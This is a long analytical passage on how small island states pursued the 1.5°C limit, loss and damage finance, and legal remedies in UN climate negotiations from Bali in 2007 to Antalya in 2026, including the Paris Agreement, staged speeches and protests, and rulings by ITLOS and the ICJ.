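The islands gained their most important new allies through the High Ambition Coalition, organised by Tony de Brum, the foreign minister of the Marshall Islands. De Brum was nine and fishing with his grandfather in 1954 when the United States tested its largest hydrogen bomb at Bikini Atoll. He could speak with unusual authority about a small people suffering from a great power's decisions, but in 2015 he used that authority mostly in private. From about July, he held informal meetings with ministers from rich and poor countries to find out what they could all support.

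The coalition went public on 8 December, four days before the conference ended, when the EU announced that it was working with 79 African, Caribbean and Pacific countries. The United States joined the next day and Brazil soon after. On the last day, de Brum led ministers from the coalition into the hall, many wearing strips of Marshallese coconut leaf on their jackets. The coalition wanted a legally binding agreement with recognition of 1.5°C, a long-term path away from fossil fuels, new pledges every five years and common rules for checking what countries did.

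De Brum was more flexible than AOSIS, the alliance his country belonged to. In September 2015, AOSIS was still demanding "well below 1.5 degrees", while de Brum told a reporter that he wanted to stay under 2°C, and "under 1.5 degrees, if possible", which is close to what the treaty eventually contained. A rich country could join him without accepting the alliance's full demand.

The coalition gave the islands partners whose support mattered to everyone. It also gave the EU and the United States the help they had wanted since Copenhagen in pressing China and India, who were now being asked to accept regular reviews and common rules. Neither China nor India joined the coalition, but both accepted the final text.

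### The wording of Article 2 and the price of Article 8

In Article 2, the parties set a goal of holding warming to "well below 2°C" and "pursuing efforts" to limit it to 1.5°C. They recognized that limiting warming to 1.5°C would significantly reduce the risks and impacts of climate change.

| Text | Main goal | Place of 1.5°C | Legal force |
|---|---|---|---|
| AOSIS demand, 2009 | Below 1.5°C | The goal itself | A binding treaty |
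| Copenhagen Accord, 2009 | Below 2°C | A possible stronger goal, for an assessment by 2015 | Political; the conference only took note of it |
| Cancún decision, 2010 | Below 2°C | A possible replacement, for the 2013–2015 review | COP decision |
| Paris Agreement, 2015 | Well below 2°C | A limit that countries pursue efforts to meet | Treaty, but with no share for any country |

Participants and researchers disagree about how much this wording requires. Fletcher and Hare say that large emitters wanted 1.5°C to be a non-binding aspiration and that the islands succeeded in making it legally binding. *Methane and the Paris Agreement temperature goals* gives the more usual reading, in which Article 2 sets a single aspirational goal of staying well below 2°C and as close to 1.5°C as possible. Lamboll and Rogelj, in *Future-proofing interpretations of the Paris Agreement's limit of well below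 2 °C*, take a position in between, treating "well below 2°C" as the stricter legal ceiling and the pursuit of 1.5°C as a duty that continues even after warming passes that level.

Lamboll and Rogelj also calculated how much stricter "well below 2°C" is than the Cancún goal of "below 2°C". Analysts had usually read the Cancún goal as a two-in-three chance of staying below 2°C. Based on the science available around the time of the Paris talks, that corresponds to a best estimate of 1.83°C for peak warming. A 90% chance, which is one reading of "well below", corresponds to about 1.54°C. Under that reading, the "well below 2°C" goal in Article 2 is almost as demanding as the 1.5°C goal, but the treaty doesn't define "well below", and a government can choose the easier reading.

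Rich countries watched the treaty's legal obligations closely. The final draft said that developed countries "shall" take the lead by setting emission targets for their whole economies. American lawyers objected because a binding target might have forced President Obama to seek approval from a hostile Senate. Minutes before the conference adopted the agreement, an official read out a change from "shall" to "should" as a technical correction. The United States did not object in this way to the 1.5°C wording, which suggests its lawyers thought it created no new American obligation.

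The islands were just as careful about compensation. *The Paris Agreement and climate change negotiations* (Ourbak and Magnan, 2017) lists three demands the islands said they would not give up: recognition of their special circumstances, an ambitious binding agreement with the 1.5°C limit, and a place in the treaty for loss and damage. Ourbak had handled talks with low-lying countries for the French presidency, so he saw much of the bargaining himself.

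The islands got their separate article on loss and damage, Article 8. But paragraph 51 of the conference decision accompanying the treaty states that this article does not "provide a basis for any liability or compensation". Several rich countries would not have signed without that sentence.

If governments agree to a 1.5°C limit and then exceed it, the victims have a much stronger argument for compensation. Rich countries therefore had less reason to fear the limit once paragraph 51 had ruled out compensation under Article 8. It is unclear whether anyone explicitly traded the limit for this exclusion. The islands did not give up every legal claim, since the exclusion covers only Article 8. When they joined the agreement, the Marshall Islands, Tuvalu, Nauru and several others declared that they kept their rights under other international law.

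### What half a degree is worth

Governments in Paris put 1.5°C in the treaty before asking the IPCC for a full comparison with 2°C. McGushin, Tcholakov and Hajat write in *Climate Change and Human Health* (2018) that the temperature targets came more from opinion than from evidence, although the evidence has since caught up.

In its October 2018 report, the IPCC projected that the world's coral reefs would decline by a further 70 to 90% at 1.5°C of warming and by more than 99% at 2°C. It expected the sea to rise by 26 to 77 centimetres by 2100 at 1.5°C, compared with its level around 1995, and by about 10 centimetres more at 2°C. Limiting warming to 1.5°C would expose up to 10 million fewer people to the resulting risks. The IPCC also warned that somewhere between 1.5°C and 2°C, the ice sheets of Greenland and Antarctica could begin an irreversible loss that would raise the sea by several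 metres over centuries or longer.

Ten centimetres of extra sea-level rise could bring chronic flooding forward by years on the lowest atoll islands. The difference for corals matters even more, because islands have some chance of remaining able to rebuild themselves if a tenth or more of the world's reefs survive, and very little chance if almost none do.

The figures support the islands' argument that half a degree matters, but not their slogan's literal claim that limiting warming to 1.5°C would keep them alive. Climate Analytics' *Key Messages for Small Island Developing States* (2018) notes that small islands face multiple high risks and possibly irreversible losses even at 1.5°C.

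The report also found that to stay at or near 1.5°C, the world would have to cut its carbon dioxide emissions by about 45% between 2010 and 2030 and reach net zero around 2050, compared with around 2070 for 2°C. Governments that had accepted 1.5°C as a distant hope now had a date that voters, investors and judges could hold them to.

### Who won the limit

The sceptical view is that rich states accepted 1.5°C because it required nothing of them. About 150 countries had submitted their climate pledges by October 2015, before ministers agreed on the limit. Christiana Figueres, head of the UNFCCC secretariat, was already worried that the pledges would lead to about 3°C of warming. The lower limit did not oblige any government to change its pledge. *From Targets to Action* warns that arguments about whether 1.5°C is feasible distract from the policies needed to reach any target at all.

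This view explains the wording well, but not why some governments resisted it. The Copenhagen Accord also relied on voluntary pledges, and China still tried to remove the number. In Paris, Saudi Arabia and India were still fighting the expert review. Governments don't usually spend limited negotiating time on words they expect to have no effect. These governments seem to have expected others to use 1.5°C against them when new pledges were due, and the islands wanted it for the same reason. AOSIS still uses it this way. In *Countries Cannot Walk Away From 1.5C* (2026), it calls the figure the limit that countries "committed to pursue".

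The opposite view, that AOSIS won the limit through its own efforts, is right about where the number came from. The islands commissioned the early research, invented the slogan, demanded the review and kept pressing for 1.5°C after campaigners and African leaders had moved on. Without them, the Paris Agreement would probably contain only some version of a 2°C limit.

Persistence does not explain why the small island states succeeded in 2015. The largest change since the 2009 Copenhagen conference was in who supported the 1.5°C limit. The number of supporters barely grew, since more than 100 nations had already backed the limit in Copenhagen, according to Common Dreams. But France, which in 2009 had promised African governments money to drop the limit, presided over the 2015 conference and helped the islands secure it. The EU and the United States also joined a coalition that asked for it.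 The expert review made this change easier to defend. Rich states also wanted the islands' help against China and India, and they knew by then that the treaty would let each country set its own target.

The power of the islands' allies explains more of the result than the islands' moral standing does, and the interests of strong states explain why the islands did not get more. Their other demands in Paris are the best test of this. They made the same moral case, with many of the same allies, when they asked for easier access to public grants for adaptation, but Ourbak and Magnan report that they did not get it. They also failed to keep open the possibility of compensation under Article 8. Both demands would have cost rich countries money, while the temperature limit did not require them to pay anything.

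## What the staged speeches and protests achieved

The speeches and protests that made the small islands famous are the best place to look for whether moral standing can move a government without much help from allies, because an island's delegate at a microphone has little to offer except an argument. Their effect is also easier to check than that of a treaty clause that took seven years to win, because the speaker asks for something publicly and other governments then either grant it or don't.

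### The American reversal in Bali

By the last day of the Bali conference in December 2007, governments had settled most of a plan for two years of talks on a new climate agreement, but they were still arguing over one sentence about developing countries. The draft called on these countries to take "measurable, reportable and verifiable" action on emissions, with technology and money from rich countries. India proposed moving the three adjectives to the end of the sentence, so that others could check the rich countries' support too.

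*Final hours of drama that led to the Bali decision* (Jhamtani and Raman, 2007) describes what followed. The EU supported India. Paula Dobriansky, who led the American delegation, said she could not accept the change, and people in the hall booed her. South Africa called her criticism of developing countries "most unwelcome". Mali, Brazil, Indonesia, Tuvalu, Pakistan and Uganda were among those who then spoke for the amendment. Kevin Conrad of Papua New Guinea spoke only after them, asking the United States to lead or get out of the way. Dobriansky then spoke again and joined the consensus.

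Dobriansky reversed her refusal after 24 minutes, according to a Reuters chronology reposted in Climate Change Action's *US U-Turn at Bali* (2007). She said afterwards that she had not consulted Washington, and that the speakers from developing countries had convinced her they were serious about acting on climate change. Negotiators rarely say in public that speeches changed their minds.

*Bali High* (Bodansky, 2007) gives a more mundane explanation, that the dispute was over a comma. Bodansky, a law professor who attended the conference but missed the final session, heard this from a source he considered reliable. With a comma before "measurable, reportable and verifiable", the words arguably covered both developing countries' actions and rich countries' support, while without it they covered only the support. In this account, the Americans could not tell which version India was proposing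 because India read it aloud, and they accepted it once other delegates confirmed the comma. The adopted text, reproduced in Earth Negotiations Bulletin's *Summary report, 3–15 December 2007* (2007), includes the comma.

Both explanations can be true, since the comma gave the Americans an easy way to back down and the booing put pressure on them to take it. Bodansky could not say why they objected instead of asking India to clarify. Goldmark, who observed the talks for the campaign group Environmental Defense, recalls in *Bali Bulletin* that reporters and campaigners filled the sides and back of the room and that not one of about 190 countries spoke up for the United States. Two days earlier, the EU had also threatened to boycott a meeting of major economies that the White House was planning for January.

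Nobody can separate Conrad's influence from everyone else's. He was supporting an Indian amendment, not an island demand, and larger countries had already argued for it. People may have remembered his line because a White House aide, James Connaughton, had just told reporters that American leadership required others to "fall in line and follow", and demonstrators had been mocking him for it.

The United States also gave up very little. Bodansky notes that it had already kept numerical targets for rich countries out of the plan. The Center for Global Development (2007) pointed out that China and India had "blinked" as well. In the Council of American Ambassadors' *A New Chapter in Climate Diplomacy*, Dobriansky later presented the result as a win for the United States and others. Bali shows that pressure from a hall full of delegates can make a superpower drop a position within the hour, at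 least when the position is minor.

### The cabinet meeting under water

On 17 October 2009, President Mohamed Nasheed of the Maldives, his vice-president and 11 ministers held a cabinet meeting in diving gear, four metres underwater in a lagoon. They sat at tables behind nameplates for half an hour, communicated by hand signals and signed an "SOS from the frontline" on a plastic slate. According to the Maldives President's Office, the declaration called on the world to cut carbon dioxide to 350 ppm, and the government planned to present it in Copenhagen that December.

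In *This is going to be much bigger than we thought* (Jackson, 2025), Shauna Aminath, who organised the event for the president's office, says that few of the ministers could dive and that teaching them took about two months. They had to learn not to kick up sand, which would have spoiled the picture. The organisers kept journalists out of the water for the same reason, though one jumped in and they had to haul him out.

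The Maldives' underwater cabinet meeting worked as publicity. DW wrote that almost every news agency and television station covered it. Nepal's prime minister took his cabinet to Mount Everest later that year. Benoit Mayer, a professor of climate law, told Jackson that the picture of the meeting was among the first to "put a face on climate change", which editors had until then illustrated with polar bears.

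Claims that it affected the negotiations are weaker. E-International Relations says the coverage gave the islands "strategic leverage" in Copenhagen, and the climate scientist Joeri Rogelj told Jackson that the picture put the 1.5°C target "front and centre". But the ministers' declaration asked for 350 ppm of carbon dioxide, and the government's own account of the day doesn't mention 1.5°C. The 350 ppm demand was not met, and the concentration has since risen above 425 ppm. The Copenhagen Accord, reached two months later, kept to 2°C.

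The picture also looks more awkward now. Mayer worries that it cast the Maldives as the main victim of climate change, when the country has just built an airport terminal that could double its visitors to seven million a year.

### Ian Fry's tears

On 9 December 2009, a dispute over Tuvalu's draft treaty stopped the session in Copenhagen. Tuvalu's negotiator, Ian Fry, asked the president for a suspension, and she granted it (Democracy Now!, 2009). His supporters then rallied outside the doors of the hall. Carnegie Council's *Changing the Tide for Small Island Nations* (2009) incorrectly reported that Tuvalu had "stormed out". Fry spoke three days later, on 12 December.

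In the second speech, Fry asked the conference to put a legally binding treaty in front of the leaders about to arrive. He complained that the fate of the world depended on "some senators in the U.S. Congress" and suggested that Barack Obama could honour his new Nobel Peace Prize by dealing with climate change. Then, close to tears, he said he had woken up crying that morning. He finished with "The fate of my country rests in your hands", according to the transcript in Grist's *Tuvalu to Obama and the Senate* (2009).

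The Belgian climate scientist Jean-Pascal van Ypersele, writing in Links' *Maldives president addresses COP15; Tuvalu; Solomons* (2009), thought the speech moved the audience. Jonathan Pershing spoke for the United States a few minutes later and did not respond to it directly. The conference produced no binding treaty.

Like the speakers in Bali, Fry had a precise request, a full hall and a decision still to come. But he was asking for far more than a change of word order. China, India and Saudi Arabia had resisted Tuvalu's proposal, and the United States could not promise a treaty that its Senate might reject. Because so many governments were opposed, no single one had to take the blame.

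Some delegates reacted with hostility. Ryan interviewed delegates during the conference for *COP 15 and Pacific Island states* (2010). New Zealand's Tim Groser told her that he understood the logic of 350 ppm but that it was politically out of reach. He condemned an "extremist negotiating culture" and criticised Tuvalu in particular. Conrad, who had been celebrated at Bali, called Tuvalu's behaviour "absolutely outrageous" and said the talks had lost days because of it. Papua New Guinea wanted a deal on payments for forests, and Tuvalu's stand was holding up the talks on one.

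Meanwhile, Tuvalu's prime minister, Apisai Ielemia, told reporters that Australia was offering other islands money for adaptation if they accepted 2°C. An official from Kiribati told Ryan that her delegation had received no such offer, and Australia refused to comment. If Ielemia was right, the public pleading at least worried Australia enough that it tried to split the islands.

### A poem, a finance plan and a lectern in the sea

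Kathy Jetñil-Kijiner, a 26-year-old poet from the Marshall Islands, performed at the opening of a UN climate summit in New York in September 2014. In her poem, she promised her baby daughter that people would fight to keep the sea from taking their home. Her husband brought the child on stage at the end, and the audience of national leaders and diplomats stood to applaud.

The UN had invited Jetñil-Kijiner to the summit. Leaders came to make announcements their officials had already written, such as France's pledge of $1 billion to the Green Climate Fund, and not to negotiate. She asked them to change course but proposed nothing they could agree to that day. Her poem could still have influenced someone who negotiated in Paris 15 months later, though there is no record of any government changing its position because of it. She later became a climate envoy for her country.

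Mia Mottley, the prime minister of Barbados, made a much more specific demand when she addressed the leaders' opening session in Glasgow on 1 November 2021. She wanted the International Monetary Fund (IMF) to create $500 billion worth of special drawing rights every year for 20 years and put them in a trust to pay for the move away from fossil fuels. Special drawing rights are a reserve asset that governments can exchange for hard currency. Mottley pointed out that rich countries' central banks had created $9 trillion in the previous 18 months. People mostly remember the speech for her warning that 2°C of warming would be a "death sentence" for islands and for parts of Africa.

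No climate conference could have agreed to this, because the IMF's members decide on special drawing rights by an 85% majority and the United States has enough votes to block them. The scheme never happened. In 2022 Mottley turned its broader aims into a programme called the Bridgetown Initiative and lobbied finance ministers for it. The World Bank later began letting vulnerable countries pause debt payments after a disaster, which was one of the programme's proposals. Barbados also became one of the first borrowers from a new IMF trust for climate and other long-term risks, although the IMF had begun planning it before her speech. The speech made Mottley famous, which must have helped her get meetings, but her gains came from two years of detailed work with lenders.

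Tuvalu's foreign minister, Simon Kofe, sent a video to the same conference. He stood at a lectern in a suit and tie with his trousers rolled up, knee-deep in the sea off Funafuti, where there had once been dry land. The camera first showed only the lectern and flags, as at any official statement, then pulled back to show the water. The pictures spread around the world before the conference showed the video. Kofe called for urgent cuts in emissions and help for people displaced by the sea. His government was also looking for ways to keep Tuvalu's statehood and fishing waters if the country lost its land.

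The Glasgow conference did nothing about Tuvalu's statehood. In a 2023 treaty with Tuvalu, Australia recognised that Tuvalu would remain a state regardless of sea-level rise. In return, Australia got a say over Tuvalu's security agreements with other countries, at a time when it was competing with China for influence in the Pacific. That is enough to explain why Australia signed, even if the video had no influence.

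### An ovation in Dubai

In Dubai in December 2023, the islands wanted governments to agree to phase out fossil fuels. "We will not sign our death certificate", said Cedric Schuster of Samoa, who chaired AOSIS. The final text only "calls on" countries to transition away from fossil fuels, and The Conversation noted that fossil fuel producers were content with it.

The closing session started late. Al-Monitor's *Hasty gavel and standing ovation bring down COP28 curtain* (2023) describes uncertainty until the last minute over whether India would object, which gave the conference president, Sultan Al Jaber, a reason to move quickly. He asked for objections, heard none and declared the text adopted about three minutes after opening the session, according to Era Environnement's *COP 28*. The island delegates were still outside, working out a common position among their 39 governments.

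When the island delegates came in, Anne Rasmussen told the COP28 president that they were "a little confused about what just happened". She then read the statement AOSIS had prepared, *An Incremental Advance when Exponential Change is Needed* (Rasmussen, 2023). She welcomed some of the outcome in the title, but told the hall that the process had failed the islands and that the text contained a "litany of loopholes". The Independent reported that she received a longer standing ovation than the deal itself, but the text did not change. A photograph in UN Climate Change's *13 December* shows a delegate from the Marshall Islands weeping.

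Rasmussen had at least as strong a moral claim as Conrad, and probably a warmer audience. But Conrad spoke while the conference was waiting for an American answer, and there was no deal until Dobriansky gave one. By the time Rasmussen spoke, nobody needed the islands' agreement any more. Saudi Arabia's delegates, who had opposed stronger wording on fossil fuels, could sit through the applause without responding.

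The gavel was not solely to blame, since governments that supported a phase-out were in the hall and any of them could have asked the president to wait. The islands might well have let the text pass, as they usually criticise a weak agreement and then accept it. But they certainly lost the moment when other governments had to wonder whether the islands would accept it.

### The walkout in Baku

A year later in Baku, governments were setting a new goal for how much money rich countries would raise for developing ones. AOSIS and the Least Developed Countries group wanted a guaranteed minimum of $39 billion a year for small islands and $220 billion for the poorest states. On 23 November 2024, a day after the conference was due to end, both groups walked out of a meeting with the presidency because the latest draft contained no such guarantee. Schuster told reporters that the islands felt nobody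 had heard them. Both groups said they were still taking part in the talks.

The two groups came back within hours. The final decision set a goal of at least $300 billion a year by 2035, a figure negotiators were already discussing when the groups left. It set no minimum share for either group, but it acknowledged their special needs and called for payments from the main UN climate funds to at least triple by 2030 compared with 2022. Other developing countries can apply to those funds too, and it is unclear whether the walkout influenced the wording. Schuster (2024), in *COP29 Closing Plenary*, announced that AOSIS was joining the consensus but had hoped for a process that better protected the most vulnerable.

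The tactic's weakness is that a delegation cannot use its veto from outside the room. Everyone in Baku also knew that the islands needed the money more than donors needed to give it. Rich countries opposed the islands, and so did much of the developing world, because a guaranteed share for some poor countries leaves less for the others.

### How far the pattern holds

| Performance | Main demand | Who stood in the way | Could the audience decide it then? | What happened |
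|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bali, 2007 | Accept one amendment | The United States alone | Yes | Accepted within the hour |
| Underwater cabinet, 2009 | 350 ppm of carbon dioxide | Most large emitters | No | Not in the Copenhagen Accord |
| Fry, 2009 | A binding treaty for leaders to consider | Several large emitters | Yes | No treaty |
| Jetñil-Kijiner, 2014 | A change of course | No one in particular | No | Pledges already prepared |
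| Mottley, 2021 | $500 billion a year through the IMF | The IMF's largest members | No | Smaller measures, after long lobbying |
| Kofe, 2021 | Faster cuts and help for displaced people | No one in particular | No | No direct result; a treaty with Australia in 2023 |
| Rasmussen, 2023 | A fossil fuel phase-out | Oil producers and others | No, the text had passed | No change |
| Walkout, 2024 | Guaranteed shares of climate finance | Donors and some developing countries | Yes | No guaranteed shares |

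Bali was the only case that combined a precise demand, a lone opponent, a live audience and an open decision, and the only one that produced a quick concession. That pattern rests on one success, and the demand at Bali was also the easiest on the list to meet, which may explain the concession as well as the other four features do.

In Katowice in 2018, Rueanna Haynes of St Kitts and Nevis told a full hall it was absurd that governments could not "welcome" a scientific report they had asked for. Delegates applauded her, but Saudi Arabia, the United States, Russia and Kuwait still refused to do so. The four countries could share the embarrassment, and none of them had promised to lead on climate.

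Minutes before the Glasgow conference ended in 2021, India, supported by China, asked to weaken a line on coal power from "phase out" to "phase down". The Marshall Islands and Fiji objected publicly, again to applause, and then gave way. India was nearly as exposed to public criticism as the United States had been in Bali, but unlike the islands, it was prepared to risk the whole agreement over coal. Public shame seems to work only on a government that would rather give way than be blamed for the collapse of the talks.

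A public audience may not be necessary. Nasheed asked his question about his country going extinct in a closed meeting in Copenhagen, and it seems to have helped the islands. He had a precise request, and the people in the room were making a decision at that moment.

### What researchers have measured

Almost none of these performances has been properly tested for its effect. Journalists described the coverage of the underwater meeting but did not count it, and there seem to be no published experiments comparing how people respond to one of these speeches with how they respond to a plain statement of the same facts. The Observatoire du multilatéralisme repeats a complaint from Águeda Corneloup and Mol that there is little systematic research on the islands' strategies. Águeda Corneloup and Mol's own study covers a whole campaign, so it cannot isolate the effect of the underwater meeting.

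For *The Normative Influence of Climate Movements on the UNFCCC COP Negotiations*, Samuel (2025) interviewed 20 experts and analysed the cover decisions of climate conferences to find out how ideas such as climate justice enter official texts. She concludes that campaigners introduce these ideas and that sympathetic states, alliances and individuals then bring them into the negotiations, while governments that depend on fossil fuels resist. Her findings support the view that island speakers matter because they help bring a campaign's ideas into the negotiations over years, but don't show that any single speech got a clause into a decision.

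To credit a speech with a concession, a researcher would need to know a government's position before and after the speech, and preferably have an account from the official who changed it. Applause and news coverage can't replace this evidence. Much of the applause in the negotiating halls comes from campaigners and governments that already agree, and in Dubai the loudest applause came after the decision. Dobriansky's explanation in Bali comes closest to this evidence, but she had an obvious reason to say she was persuaded rather than shamed.

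### Whether repetition dulls the effect

Emotional pleas had become so common by the 2019 Madrid conference that Bill Hare, the islands' long-time scientific ally, called it "the crying COP". He had seen more tears there than at the previous 24 summits, according to Climate Centre's *The crying COP*. One speaker complained that leaders had voiced the same concerns "over and over but no one is listening".

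This is suggestive at best. Nobody has measured whether delegates respond less to the tenth such speech than to the first, and the islands' failure to win money for loss and damage in Madrid had other causes, including donors' fear of an open-ended bill. But journalists need something new, and the performances have become more elaborate. A year after his address from the sea, Kofe announced that Tuvalu would copy itself into a virtual world so that something of it would survive, which *How to leave a sinking nation* (Dev, 2025) calls a "sensational plan". The performers tire too. Island Innovation's *The Moana effect* quotes a delegate from Vanuatu as saying in Baku, "we're tired".

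Small island states kept both the 1.5°C limit and loss and damage on the agenda by repeating their demands until other governments had their own reasons to agree. Repeated stunts and pleas may stop moving ministers, but ministers still have to answer a demand if it comes with a specific text and the conference cannot finish without a reply.

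## What the islands have gained in emissions, money and law since Paris

The islands won their 1.5°C limit in 2015 and a loss and damage fund in 2022. Whether those words were worth the effort depends on what countries have since emitted and paid, and on what courts now say they owe, and the answer differs for emissions, money and law.

### From more than 4°C to about 2.6°C

According to a draft cover decision negotiated at COP31 in Antalya, UNFCCC's *Presidency-led Party-driven cover decision* (2026), some projections made before the Paris Agreement pointed to more than 4°C of warming, while today's national plans would lead to around 2.6°C if governments carried them out in full.

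The first figure is a high-end forecast of warming without new policies, while the second assumes that every government keeps its promises. The improvement is smaller if we compare only pledges, since those made in 2015 already pointed to about 3°C. On that basis, projected warming has fallen by roughly 0.4°C in 11 years, which is still close to the half degree that the islands spent seven years fighting over.

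Much of this progress has causes the islands did not control. Solar panels and batteries became cheap, largely because Chinese factories made so many of them. Some older forecasts also assumed a coal boom that never came. China had its own reasons to burn less coal in its cities, including severe air pollution.

The best argument for giving the islands some credit is that their 1.5°C limit can be traced from the Paris Agreement into British law. The IPCC report on that limit, which governments requested in Paris, gave a date of around 2050 for reaching net zero emissions. After it came out, Britain asked its official climate advisers to reconsider its target, and in 2019 it replaced a legal duty to cut emissions by 80% with a duty to reach net zero by 2050. But nobody knows how much this has reduced Britain's emissions, and cheap solar power would have spread under a 2°C limit too.

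Meanwhile the planet has kept warming. The World Meteorological Organization put 2024 at about 1.55°C above pre-industrial levels, the first calendar year above 1.5°C, and 2025 at about 1.44°C. A strong El Niño, a natural Pacific warming that raises global temperatures for about a year, was under way during the Antalya talks. In *Why we stay in the room*, Fiji's chief negotiator, Michael (2026), cites the UN Environment Programme as confirming that the world can no longer avoid exceeding 1.5°C.

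### What the limit does once the world has passed it

Temperatures roughly stop rising when the world's net carbon dioxide emissions reach zero, but they do not fall by much. To lower them, countries would have to remove carbon dioxide from the air and store it permanently. The IPCC estimates that lowering the temperature by a tenth of a degree takes about 220 billion tonnes of removal, more than five years of current global emissions. Even that would not undo the damage to an atoll, because the sea would still be rising and a reef that died during the overshoot might not grow back.

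The limit still gives negotiators an agreed level from which to measure overshoot. Under the Antalya draft, governments would have resolved to return warming to below 1.5°C "as early as possible within this century" and to limit both the size and the length of the overshoot.

Passing the 1.5°C limit also strengthens the islands' claim to money. Barbados's prime minister, Mia Mottley, told leaders in Antalya that overshoot was "a debt of heat borrowed against our children's future", according to Michael. The draft acknowledged that the past emissions of developed countries had used up about four-fifths of the carbon dioxide the world could emit for an even chance of staying below 1.5°C. A government that wants help with a sea wall has a stronger claim if it can point to a broken promise and the countries that did most to break it than if it can only ask for aid.

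Governments could use overshoot as an excuse for delay by promising that someone will clean up the air after 2050. The last version of the Antalya text suggests how this might happen. Its only hard number for the energy system, Michael writes, was an aspiration to expand carbon capture to the scale of a billion tonnes by 2035. Even if all of that came out of the air, a billion tonnes a year would take about 220 years to reverse a tenth of a degree of warming. Most carbon capture takes carbon dioxide from chimneys, which avoids new emissions but doesn't remove what is already in the air.

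### The loss and damage fund

Governments agreed to create a fund for loss and damage in Sharm el-Sheikh, Egypt, in November 2022, 30 years after they dropped the islands' insurance pool. Floods had covered much of Pakistan that summer, and Pakistan was chairing the Group of 77 and China, so the demand came from the whole bloc of developing countries and from a nation of well over 200 million people. In the last days of the conference, the European Union (EU) dropped its opposition on condition that the money went to the most vulnerable and that more countries paid in. The United States then gave way too.

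Unlike the 1991 plan, the fund has no formula for what each rich country must pay. Payments are voluntary, and under the 2023 Dubai decision that set the fund's rules, the arrangements do not involve liability or compensation. Governments pledged about $700 million in Dubai, but by late 2025 the total had risen only to around $800 million, and part of that was still unpaid. The United States, which had pledged $17.5 million, gave up its place on the fund's board in 2025.

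The fund planned to spend $250 million in its first round, with each request capped at $20 million. According to Michael, countries asked for $2.8 billion, about eight times the $342 million that was eventually available. Because each request was capped, even the total requested is a poor measure of countries' losses. Carbon Brief's *COP31* (2026) links to its own calculation that a $20 million claim from Nepal would cover 0.7% of the cost of the country's floods. That puts the cost at nearly $2.9 billion, about as much as all the requests to the fund combined.

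The sums for adaptation are larger, but so is the shortfall. Michael cites UNEP estimates that developing countries will need about $305 billion a year by 2035, and that developed countries provided around $30 billion in public money in 2024. The islands and other developing countries wanted governments to triple adaptation finance, and the final Antalya text reaffirmed the tripling without giving a baseline. Tripling $30 billion would cover 29% of the need, while tripling $20 billion would cover only 20%. An earlier draft had offered at least $120 billion a year by 2035, or 39% of the need, but Inter Press Service's *COP31 Cover Deal Collapses as EU and Others Reject Draft* (2026) reports that later versions left the figure out.

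The islands have done better at shaping who decides on the money and how. *Fiji rejects COP31 'failure' label* (Naimatau, 2026) reports that they obtained three seats on the Adaptation Fund's board in Antalya. Michael, who is also the top civil servant in Fiji's environment ministry, told reporters that funding guidance Fiji had helped to write unlocked $175 million for the country in 2026, about 36 times the ministry's budget. He was defending his delegation's work, and Fiji might have received some of the money anyway. But if he is even half right, a small country can gain more from a few people who understand a climate fund's rules than from a famous speech.

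### Two courts

A climate conference can adopt only what every government will tolerate. Since 2021, some islands have put much of their effort into courts, which can rule without that agreement.

Tuvalu and Antigua and Barbuda founded a commission of small island states during the 2021 Glasgow climate conference to ask the International Tribunal for the Law of the Sea for an opinion. The UN's law of the sea treaty requires states to prevent, reduce and control pollution of the ocean, but governments drafted it before they were thinking about climate change. In May 2024 the tribunal held unanimously that greenhouse gas emissions count as such pollution because they heat the sea and make it more acidic. States must therefore take all necessary measures to prevent, reduce and control these emissions, guided by the best available science and by international standards that include the 1.5°C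 limit. The tribunal added that a state does not meet this duty simply by complying with the Paris Agreement. The United States, the largest historical emitter, has never joined the treaty, so the opinion matters less for it than for most other states.

The larger case began in 2019 with a group of law students at the University of the South Pacific in Vanuatu. They wanted the International Court of Justice (ICJ), the UN's highest court, to say what states owe one another on climate change. The UN General Assembly can request an advisory opinion from the court by majority vote, so a single oil exporter could not block the request as it might at a COP. Vanuatu's government took up the idea and gathered more than 130 countries as co-sponsors. In March 2023 the Assembly adopted the request without a vote. It asked the court what states must do to protect the climate, and what the legal consequences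 are for states that have caused significant harm, in particular to small islands.

In a unanimous opinion in July 2025, the International Court of Justice held that states have a duty under general international law to prevent significant harm to the environment, even if they are outside the climate treaties. The islands had been quoting the same principle from the preamble of the 1992 Convention. Several large emitters had argued at the hearings that the climate treaties already contained all the relevant duties, which would have suited them because the Paris Agreement lets each government write its own pledge.

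The court also limited countries' freedom to choose their pledges. Each pledge must reflect a country's highest possible ambition, and together the pledges should be capable of meeting the temperature goal. Article 2 mentions both 2°C and 1.5°C, but the judges concluded that 1.5°C had become the "primary temperature goal". They relied on later COP decisions, especially those from Glasgow and Dubai, in which governments had resolved to pursue the lower figure. The court used these texts to interpret the treaty although delegates had treated them as political messages, so negotiators now have good reason to care about the exact wording of cover decisions.

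On the second question, the court held that a state can break the law by failing to protect the climate from emissions, including through fossil fuel production, exploration licences and subsidies. Under the ordinary rules, that state must stop and may have to pay for the damage. Tuvalu, Nauru and others had kept this route to compensation open when they joined the Paris Agreement. The court added that a state that loses one of the elements of statehood, such as its territory, does not necessarily cease to be a state.

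None of this gives an island money, and an advisory opinion is not binding. An island that sues for damages must show a sufficiently direct and certain link between one country's conduct and the island's losses, which the judges called difficult but not impossible. The defendant must also accept the court's jurisdiction, which neither the United States nor China does in general. After Antalya, Michael was still asking how anyone could hold countries with a clear historical responsibility to account, according to Islands Business' *Fiji says COP 31 outcome exposed divisions*.

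Yet governments have acted as though the opinion matters. In early 2026, when Vanuatu circulated a draft General Assembly resolution on putting it into practice, the US State Department urged other countries to press Vanuatu to withdraw the draft. This suggests that the US expected at least some countries to take the resolution seriously.

### From Belém to Antalya

In Dubai in 2023, governments called for a transition away from fossil fuels but did not say how or when. Two years later, at COP30 in Belém, Brazil, many of them wanted a roadmap for the transition. Perry World House's *Reflections from COP30* counts 29 countries that signed a letter demanding one and notes press reports of more than 80 supporters. Several fossil fuel producers said they would not accept one. As a compromise, according to Carbon Brief's *COP30*, the conference's Brazilian president offered to prepare roadmaps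 outside the formal UN process.

The dispute resumed in Antalya under an unusual arrangement in which Türkiye hosted the conference and held the presidency, while Australia ran the negotiations. Australia had bid to host the conference together with the Pacific islands, so the islands had a sympathetic partner in charge of the text. In October, at a preparatory meeting in Fiji with a leaders' session in Tuvalu, the islands had called for deep and rapid cuts to keep the overshoot small, and for no retreat from what was agreed in Dubai.

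The first draft of the cover decision mentioned the transition away from fossil fuels, according to Inter Press Service, but Saudi Arabia and other oil producers opposed it and later versions left it out. The final text, which the presidency called the Antalya Pact, referred to the Dubai agreement but did not mention the transition.

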